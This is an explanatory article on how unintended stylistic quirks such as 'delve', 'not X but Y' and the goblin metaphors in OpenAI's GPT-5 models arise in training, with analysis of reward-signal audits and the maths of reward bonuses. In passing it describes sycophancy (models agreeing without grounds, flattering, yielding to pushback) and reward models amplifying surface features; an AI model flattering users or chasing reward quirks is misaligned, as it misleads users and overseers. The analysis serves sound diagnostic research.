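# Unexplained stylistic quirks in language models after training changes, and how developers diagnose them

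## What a stylistic quirk is and where in training it can enter

A stylistic quirk in a large language model is a word, image, theme or turn of phrase that the model uses more often than the task calls for and that its developer did not intend. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Examples of quirks include "delve" in scientific abstracts, sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another ("it's not a tool, it's a partner"), and the goblins in the metaphors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A quirk can appear or grow with a new version of a model, and the company that built the model may not know why. To find the cause, developers have to work back through the whole process that turns raw text into an assistant.

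A verbal tic is a quirk that consists of a recurring word or phrase. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a tic as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need", which also covers stock openings and fixed paragraph rhythms. To establish recurrence, an observer needs to see the pattern repeatedly across comparable tasks or within one long conversation. It is harder to establish that the pattern is only weakly tied to communicative need, because that requires judging the context, which a word count can't do. Recurring images and themes are looser patterns, since a model can mention the sea in answer after answer without repeating a phrase.

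### What does not count as a quirk

To take an invented example, suppose an updated model starts to call all sorts of things "ballast", such as an emergency fund, a test suite, or the second paragraph of a cover letter. But if a user asks why an empty tanker pumps seawater into its tanks, "ballast" is the right word, and the answer may need it ten times. Wu and colleagues make the same allowance for technical terms in general, and recommend comparing a model's prose with language that serves a similar purpose and audience.

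Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tried to measure this border for a Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese commentators associate with chatbots. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in the output of five commercial models as in a collection of human texts. The researchers then checked 307 of the models' uses to see whether the context gave any reason to bring up X and reject it. For example, saying that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk helps a user who has just upgraded the processor to no effect, but if nobody has mentioned the processor, it corrects a view that no one held. By this test, 52.8% of the models' uses were correct but unneeded, and only 1.3% were defective. A third of 33 human uses were also unneeded. The human sample is tiny, and a Claude model produced the labels before an audit, so the gap between people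 and models is only a rough estimate. Because so few of the models' uses were defective, a check for accuracy or grammar will pass nearly all of them.

A developer can also want a stylistic habit. OpenAI once offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality whose instructions called for "playful use of language", so playful answers in that mode were intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the mentions of goblins that came with them were an accident. Readers outside the company cannot always tell from the text which habits were intended. If a developer asks for warmth and gets the same warm phrase in every reply, it presumably did not want the phrase, but only the developer knows.

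Sycophancy is a different fault from a stylistic quirk, though people often complain about the two together. It concerns what a model endorses. A sycophantic model agrees without grounds, praises too much, or changes its answer when the user pushes back without new evidence. A model can be sycophantic in a single sentence, as Wu and colleagues point out, and it can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim. A model that opens every reply with "Great question" is both repetitive and sycophantic. Developers can find repetition by counting phrases, but to find sycophancy they have to compare what the model approved with what the situation warranted.

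### How an assistant is made, and where a habit gets in

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. If enough of the pretraining text came from management blogs that overuse "ballast", the base model would overuse the word too.

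*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that the "not X but Y" habit has a source of this kind in copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages, where the figure is associated with engagement. This is plausible but has not yet been measured. For single words, the evidence suggests a different source. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) took 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts and looked for them in human-written abstracts, news text and Wikipedia. ChatGPT used the words far more often than any of these texts did. Juzek and Ward used the texts as stand-ins for the training data because they did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on.

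Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, strongly affects style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. These figures don't measure any particular quirk, but such a wide gap suggests that much of what readers recognise as a chatbot's voice develops after pretraining.

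Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model to imitate chosen example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes these examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Both sources can introduce quirks. For example, a few hundred answers might contain the word "ballast" because a contractor, or an older model, overused it. The older model can come from another company. One version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 2.2 million examples, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that their sources included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

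The next place a quirk can enter is preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a human or a model judged better. A judge who skims may take "ballast" for a sign of good writing and pick the answer that contains it more often. This preference can be very slight. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed people pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, and people chose the one with more of the words that chatbots overuse 52.4% of the time.

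The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as the judges would. The reward model learns only from which answers won and lost, and it can easily pick up surface features from them. In the experiments behind *WorldPM* (2025), human choices correlated with stylistic features such as length, but the reward model's predictions correlated with them more strongly (less so as the model and its training data grew). A slight preference for "ballast" among the judges could therefore become a stronger one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested both reward models and AI judges, reports a large skew, an 89.5% preference for structured responses. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which passes the judges' preferences straight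 to the assistant.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is called a rollout, and any score used this way is called a reward signal. The score may come from a reward model, a rule (such as whether a program runs) or an AI judge. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like, and says that "each one has its quirks".

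In this set-up, the score belongs to the answer as a whole. If a clear explanation of inflation scores well and happens to contain the word "ballast", the update makes both the explanation and the word more likely. Over thousands of rollouts, such accidents should roughly cancel out unless answers with the word score higher on average, which would happen if the reward model favoured it. Developers commonly limit such changes by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Olmo 3's developers ran their RL stage without this penalty.

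Developers usually repeat these steps, revising the preference data and the reward model and feeding a model's output back into training. Rollouts from one round can serve as example answers in the next round of SFT, as OpenAI describes in its account of the goblins. Once "ballast" is in those examples, training on them can preserve the habit even if the word is no longer rewarded. Anthropic states that some of the synthetic text in Claude Opus 5's training came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, so a habit could begin in a model the public has never used.

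A finished model's style can change without further training. The developer places a system prompt, a set of instructions, before the user's conversation. A single stray use of "ballast" in an example sentence there could lead the model to use the word across its answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that a ChatGPT update launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

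The serving software picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. Its settings, such as the temperature (how readily it picks a less likely token), can make "ballast" more or less frequent. A company can also replace a model without changing its name. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, three days after launch, to reduce repeated tool calls. Anyone who tracked a word across that week without noting the date would have combined data from two models.

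### Why the cause is hard to find

When "ballast" turns up in a released model, one or more of these steps may be responsible. Bundled updates make the cause harder to find, because testing each change separately cannot reveal effects that arise only in combination. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into a single new model. In the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem.

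Test scores are little help in detecting or tracing a stylistic quirk. With an ordinary bug, an evaluation score drops or a training metric jumps, and engineers trace it to a specific change. OpenAI had no such signal with the goblins. Before it released the sycophantic update, the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched anyway. A word habit is even more likely to get through, because most evaluations score answers on whether they are right or useful and don't penalise an unneeded flourish in a correct sentence.

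Many tics are also rare in absolute terms. Juzek and Ward had a base version and a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue biomedical abstracts. The frequency of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, but the post-trained model still used it only about once in 20,000 words. A person reading answers one by one would hardly notice. Rarity also makes the exact multiple unreliable, because the base model's figure rests on one or two occurrences in a sample of 2.3 million words.

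To tell which stage added a habit, an investigator needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases lack them. Where they exist, the answer can vary with the size of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, SFT narrowed the spread of possible continuations by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT narrowed it by only 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A narrower spread is not itself a quirk, but this reversal is a reason to be cautious about applying a diagnosis from one model to another, even within a family.

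Researchers outside the companies usually see neither the data nor the rewards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that drop may reflect new questions and newly graded companies. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoided this problem by applying the same 24 criteria about pretraining to 41 releases. The average release met 8.9 of them. In 24 comparisons between successive versions in a model family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. The audit did not cover post-training, where public documents can also lack detail. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 confirms that preference data, user feedback and synthetic text went into training, but it gives no examples of them and does not describe how the company scored rollouts.

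A few developers publish far more. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage, along with the data mixtures, so an outsider could in principle trace "ballast" from one stage to the next. But open models may have less of the habit to trace. Peng and colleagues tested 12 open checkpoints with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on their Chinese prompts. Ten of them used "not X, but Y" less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, roughly half the human rate or lower. The five commercial models, whose training outsiders cannot inspect, ranged from 2.38 to 8.68. The open checkpoints were older and probably smaller, which may explain the difference.

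## How OpenAI traced the goblins in its GPT-5 models

The best evidence about quirks in commercial models comes from the few accounts that companies publish themselves. OpenAI published one on 29 April 2026 about the goblins and gremlins in its GPT-5 models. It concluded that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" while training ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and that the habit then spread to answers written without that personality. There is fairly good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but weaker evidence that it caused the goblins everywhere else, because OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only that reward.

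### The first count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its output for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

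OpenAI gives no absolute rates with these percentages. If one answer in 100,000 had contained the word "goblin" before, a 175% rise would still leave fewer than three in 100,000. At the time, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming. The increases could also partly reflect changes in what people asked about, and OpenAI does not report counts for comparison words, such as "dragon", that would help separate those changes from changes in the model.

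The habit may well be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI says so in its report and links to a Reddit thread where users discuss ChatGPT's language. A linguistics blogger, Ace Linguist (2026), searched their own chats and found "gremlin" in a conversation with the older model GPT-4o on 23 November 2024. The word came up often in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared on 27 March. One person's chats can't establish a rate, and people have long blamed gremlins for faulty machines. But the dates matter to the diagnosis because OpenAI does not say when it first used the Nerdy reward. If that was after GPT-4o, the reward strengthened a habit that the models already had.

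### The cluster in the Nerdy personality

The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. In a post on the forum Hacker News, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that the word came up in almost every conversation, and three times in four messages of a recent one. One example was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI links to this complaint in its report. OpenAI staff had also noticed the increase and started a second analysis.

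This time OpenAI found that the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in answers that used Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality had its own system prompt, and Nerdy's described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should enjoy the strangeness of the world and avoid self-seriousness. According to OpenAI, answers using Nerdy made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions.

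Suppose that 100,000 responses contain 1,000 mentions of goblins. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 of them, or about 27 per hundred responses, and the other 97,500 would contain 333, or about 0.34 per hundred. The totals are invented, but the ratio between the two rates does not depend on them. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. But a third of the mentions came from responses that did not use the Nerdy personality, so an explanation that covered only Nerdy would be incomplete.

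OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea calls this argument "reasonable but not enough", because internet culture can still supply the vocabulary. This is a good objection. A base model could learn from web pages that nerdy people joke about goblins, and then mention goblins mainly when a system prompt asks it to be nerdy, so the mentions would cluster in the same way even without a faulty reward.

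Differences between users could also explain part of the cluster. People who choose the Nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games that include goblins, and OpenAI does not say whether it excluded such mentions from the 66.7%. Sending the same requests to the model with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove this problem.

Comparing model versions gives better evidence that training changed something. OpenAI charted the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy, to about 40 times the earlier level. They rose by 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt was the same for both versions, which OpenAI does not state, the prompt alone cannot explain Nerdy's increase.

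### The reward that favoured creature words

The goblins seemed to become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches a model to follow personality instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model can write several responses, called rollouts, for the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not, and to see how each reward signal had scored them.

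In an invented example, a user asks why a program keeps running out of memory, and the model writes eight answers, three of which blame a goblin. If the Nerdy reward gives those three an average of 0.71 and the other five an average of 0.65, the reward uplift for the creature words is 0.06. All eight answers respond to the same question, so the uplift cannot come from goblins appearing mainly in easy tasks.

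OpenAI writes that the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality "stood out immediately". It gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is the most direct evidence in the case, because these scores shaped the model's behavior during training.

The figure shows the direction of the uplift but not its size. A dataset in which goblin answers scored slightly higher counts the same as one in which they scored far higher. OpenAI described "particularly high rewards" but published no number for how high they were. A small uplift might have been enough, since reinforcement learning applies the same preference repeatedly. But without the size, nobody outside the company can work out whether this reward could have produced a fortyfold rise.

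OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If positive and negative uplifts were equally likely, 16 or more positives out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI picked this reward out of several. If it had considered ten independent signals, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck would be about 12%. OpenAI may have audited more than 21 datasets, which would make luck a much less likely explanation.

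It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Answers that mention goblins probably also contain more jokes and figures of speech, which a reward for a playful personality is supposed to favour. OpenAI does not report a test that isolates the word, such as replacing "a little goblin in the cache" with "a small fault in the cache" and scoring both versions of the answer. Peng and colleagues used a similar control for "not X, but Y" and found that several reward models favoured the construction even when the versions matched in general quality.

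The distinction matters little during training, because an update raises the probability of the whole answer, including the word "goblin". It matters more when developers try to fix the problem. If the reward favors playfulness in general, removing goblins from the data without changing the reward may soon lead to another playful word in their place.

OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the commenter krackers guessed that the reward came from another language model, in which case the explanation "just pushes the issue down one layer". Another commenter, palmotea, guessed that the scoring model had learned the stereotype that nerds love fantasy. That would explain trolls and ogres, which OpenAI later found among the overused words, but it explains raccoons and pigeons less well. OpenAI has not said whether the score came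 from a reward model trained on human preferences or from an AI judge with written instructions, so the kind of mistake is also unknown.

### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only in the Nerdy condition. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, it tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports that as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 4%, a rate of 0.01% without it would rise to about 0.04%. The company concluded that the wider habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. It noted that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that behaviours "stay neatly scoped to the condition that produced them".

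Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made creature words more likely everywhere. A second reward that slightly favoured colourful writing could raise both curves. So could example answers in the training data that often mentioned goblins. The evidence is a correlation over time. A stronger test would be to repeat a stretch of reinforcement learning from a saved checkpoint without the Nerdy reward. If goblins still increased in ordinary answers, the Nerdy reward could not be the whole cause. OpenAI does not report running this test.

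The parallel curves that OpenAI saw in training also don't match what happened in ChatGPT between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions grew about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but 1.64-fold under the default, so the ratio between the two rates grew about 24-fold. If both rates had grown by the same proportion, that ratio would have stayed the same. Both findings could still be correct, because the curves come from samples taken during training and the figures for each personality come from the responses of released models. OpenAI does not say which model it tracked in training or what prompts it used for the samples without Nerdy.

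In ChatGPT, mentions of creatures rose more under the Quirky and Friendly personalities than under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The model may have learned to mention creatures when it wrote playfully, whatever the personality. Another possibility is that the rewards for Quirky and Friendly also favored creatures. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out in the audit, but it gives no figures for the others.

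Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, provided some evidence that the goblins had spread beyond ChatGPT's personalities. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's report, quotes a statement in which Arena confirmed the phenomenon and shared a plot of how often GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words over time. Arena said it did not instruct the models to avoid such words. It did not test any explanation for the trend.

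The blogger also tried to bring out the goblins by putting short questions to five GPT models, ten times each, but mostly failed. When asked for a creature beginning with G, and with no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. None of these three models mentioned goblins when asked an open question about fantasy and adventure. The blogger took the results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

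However, these tests were a poor match for the habit. Users had complained about goblins in metaphors, in conversations about topics such as insurance exclusions, while most of the blogger's prompts asked for a single word. Ten answers is also a very small sample. A model that used "goblin" in a quarter of its answers would still have about a 6% chance of not using it in any of ten.

### The feedback loop and GPT-5.5

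OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop carried the habit onward:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as example answers in SFT.
5. The model that learns from these examples produces the word even more readily.

The reward audit and the tracking support the first three steps. For the other two, OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model in the series, and found "many datapoints" that contained "goblin" and "gremlin". But OpenAI does not say how many examples there were, what share of the data they made up, or how many were rollouts from an earlier model. It also does not compare versions of GPT-5.5 trained with and without these examples, which would show how much they added to the habit. The fifth step is a reasonable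 hypothesis, but OpenAI has not published a test of it.

OpenAI's search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. Frogs came up too, but most of those mentions turned out to be legitimate, as a mention in an answer about pond life would be. OpenAI does not explain how it decided this, though a person or a program must have looked at the context. A developer who relied on word counts alone might have deleted useful text about frogs.

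A preference for the word "goblin" alone wouldn't explain why the models also mentioned other creatures, such as pigeons, more often. A preference for comparing problems to small, troublesome animals would explain both increases, and so would a general preference for whimsy. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

GPT-5.5 was never released with a Nerdy personality, but OpenAI still reports "another increase over GPT-5.4" in the caption to a chart of average goblin mentions over one week of use. The model therefore did not need the Nerdy prompt to produce creatures. This also fits the proposed loop, since example answers can pass a habit on to a model whose users never see the original personality.

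The increase does not show that the loop was responsible. OpenAI started to train GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, and it does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still in use. The reward could have remained in training even if the finished product had no Nerdy personality. If so, it could have taught GPT-5.5 the habit anew, but if the reward was gone, the SFT data is a much more likely cause. The two models may also have had different users doing different kinds of work, which would affect a count taken from ordinary use.

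### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. Earlier figures suggest that total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if all Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the average rate for those personalities. The drop is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt led the model to mention the creatures, because OpenAI changed the prompt while the model itself presumably stayed the same. For the same reason, the drop does not show whether the Nerdy reward had trained the model into the habit.

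To prevent the habit in later models, the company removed what it called the "goblin-affine" reward signal and filtered the training data. The report describes filtering data that contained creature words, but in a post on X, OpenAI (2026) described a narrower filter, for data "where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts". Removing all data with creature words would also remove text about zoology and folklore, but the narrower filter needs a reliable way to judge context. OpenAI has not described how its filter worked or how often it made mistakes.

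These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees began testing it in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked it to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions in Codex telling it not to mention goblins, pigeons, four other named creatures or any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

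The public learned of this instruction before OpenAI explained it. The company had posted the code for Codex's command-line version on GitHub, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* described what looked like the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5 there. The ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Gizmodo's excerpt shows that the instructions also told the model that the tone of its final answer "must match your personality". So Codex had some personality instructions of its own, and these may have encouraged it to mention the creatures. OpenAI's only comment on this is a joke that Codex is "quite nerdy".

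An instruction like this can suppress a word without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creatures back. It deletes the lines that mention goblins, then starts Codex. In principle, anyone could use it to run the same coding tasks with and without the ban and count how often the creatures appear, but OpenAI gives no such count.

The tests in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* offer a few hints about the effect of the Codex prompt, although that prompt contains far more than the ban. With the prompt, GPT-5.2 went from choosing "goblin" as its favourite word eight times in ten to never choosing it, and GPT-5.4 went from three times to none. But when the blogger asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.4 went from no goblins to three with the prompt. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" all ten times without the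 prompt and "Good" all ten times with it. Nobody has established which part of the prompt caused that reversal.

The changes to the reward and the data would be a better test of OpenAI's diagnosis, because they affect what a model learns. OpenAI's report includes no goblin counts from a model trained after these changes. Even if such a model produced no goblins, the result would not show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the examples, because OpenAI made both changes at once.

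## How preference ratings and reward scores create word habits

OpenAI's audit of the goblins showed that the Nerdy reward usually favoured creature words, but not by how much. A fortyfold rise doesn't require a very strong preference, because reinforcement learning turns a small difference in reward into a multiplication of probability. The mathematics is simple and well understood, but there is much weaker evidence that the tastes of human raters caused any particular habit, such as "delve". Example answers probably contribute as well.

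### How a bonus multiplies the odds of a word

In the usual set-up, the developer wants the model to earn a high reward without drifting far from the model it started as. Write P₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, P(y) for the new probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log(P(y)/P₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

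*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible P. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds that constraint with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − β (log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving this for log P(y) gives log P₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Therefore

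P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other P does as well, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows. Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reward adds a bonus δ to any answer that contains "ballast", and that answers with and without the word otherwise earn the same rewards. Every answer with the word gains an extra factor of exp(δ/β). The odds of the word are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. Z divides both probabilities, so it cancels, and training multiplies the odds by exp(δ/β).

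With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the odds of a word appearing are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20. For a word that appears in 0.1% of answers, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 20 to 999, so the word appears in about 2% of answers. If the developer halves β to 0.05, the factor becomes exp(6), or about 403, and the word appears in 29% of answers. For a rare word, a fortyfold rise like the one for goblins under Nerdy requires a bonus of only about 3.7 times β.

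A bonus of 0.3 corresponds to a fairly weak preference. Reward models are commonly based on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sets out. In this model, if two answers differ in reward by d, a judge prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is 57.4% for d = 0.3. It would take a few hundred comparisons to tell such a judge from someone flipping a coin. The table shows the effect other preferences would have at β = 0.1 if the reward model copied them exactly. The 52.4%, 54.4% and 65.5% preferences were measured in experiments described below.

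| How often judges pick the answer with the feature | Bonus δ | Factor for the odds | Where a feature in 0.1% of answers ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 5.8 | 0.58% |
| 57.4% | 0.30 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 610 | 38% |

Developers who skip the reward model and use DPO get the same effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, relies on a mapping between reward functions and models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rearrange the formula to give the reward in terms of P and P₀, substitute that into the Bradley–Terry model, and train the assistant to predict which answer won. An assistant that matched the judges' preferences perfectly would show the same shift of exp(δ/β).

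### Why real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that answers with and without the word are equally good in other ways. If clear answers happen to contain "ballast" more often, the word will spread even without a bonus. When a developer combines several reward signals, a signal that makes up a fifth of the total contributes only a fifth of its bonus.

The formula also describes the end point of ideal training. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses that case for rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. It predicts that a small β, which weakens the penalty, can push the model onto ever fewer outputs, reducing the variety that the penalty is meant to preserve. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode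 Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that even in ideal training, the target itself tends to concentrate on few outputs when the penalty is weak.

Some developers use no penalty, as in Olmo 3's RL stage, so β is zero and the formula gives no finite factor. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies plain reward maximisation and finds that, in idealised training, the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes exponentially as training continues. In practice, how far a habit goes then depends heavily on the length of training.

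The formula also assumes that the model produces the whole sequence, which isn't true for agents that use tools. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model with only one possible action, followed by a coin flip that sets the reward to 1 or 0. Applied to the whole sequence, the formula would raise the chance of winning, although the model cannot affect the coin. An ordinary chat answer avoids this problem because the model writes every word, but a coding agent's rollout also contains the output of other programs.

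The formula explains why weak preferences matter, but researchers can't use it to predict how common a word will become without knowing the bonus, the length of training, the word's starting frequency and β. They usually know none of these for commercial models.

### The search for the source of "delve"

"Delve" was one of the first chatbot words to attract widespread complaints, in early 2024. In a 2024 study of 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, Juzek and Ward found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They went through the words with the largest increases, excluding any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50. ChatGPT-3.5 also overused 21 of these when it rewrote abstracts from 2020, and these 21 became the study's focal words. One of them, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences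 per million words.

A popular guess was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached the models through workers who speak it. Juzek and Ward searched collections of regional English for "delve" and other words that models overuse. They found no support for the guess, though most of the collections have only about a million words each.

Next they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with post-training and one without. They used both models to score the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions, with a higher score meaning that the text is harder for the model to predict. For human abstracts, the score was 1.616 in the base model and 1.051 in the post-trained one. For ChatGPT's abstracts it fell further, from 1.633 to 0.886, so post-training had brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's style in particular. Architecture can't explain the difference because both versions share it. But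 Llama's post-training included both example answers and human feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and a score for whole abstracts doesn't measure how much individual words mattered.

In the last part of the study, Juzek and Ward tested human preferences directly by showing 201 people in India pairs of abstracts about the same paper. ChatGPT had written each pair, with instructions to use words such as "delves" and "surpasses" in one abstract and avoid them in the other. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference from control pairs could easily have been chance (p = 0.174).

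The word "delve" may have skewed the results. In half of the pairs, it appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, and raters chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstracts with the focal words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.651). Juzek and Ward suspected that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also noted that their design made some abstracts worse by requiring words such as "surpasses" even where they didn't fit the research.

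### Emulating the feedback procedure

In their 2025 follow-up study, Juzek and Ward compared continuations written by the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2, without forcing words into the text. They scored each word by how much more often the post-trained version used it. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its continuations than in the human originals.

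They then had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions outside the range of 90 to 110 words, and any that contained one of the 21 focal words, including "delve". From the 8,710 that remained, they built 30 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring version. This time they recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Many failed attention checks or answered too fast, which left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings.

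In these ratings, people preferred the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. Under a simple test, a result like this would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and they report a highly significant result (z = 33.2). However, this z-score appears to come from comparing 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, the rate expected by chance. With the same standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, a comparison with 50% gives a z of about 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.13. The preference may be real, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the reported statistics suggest.

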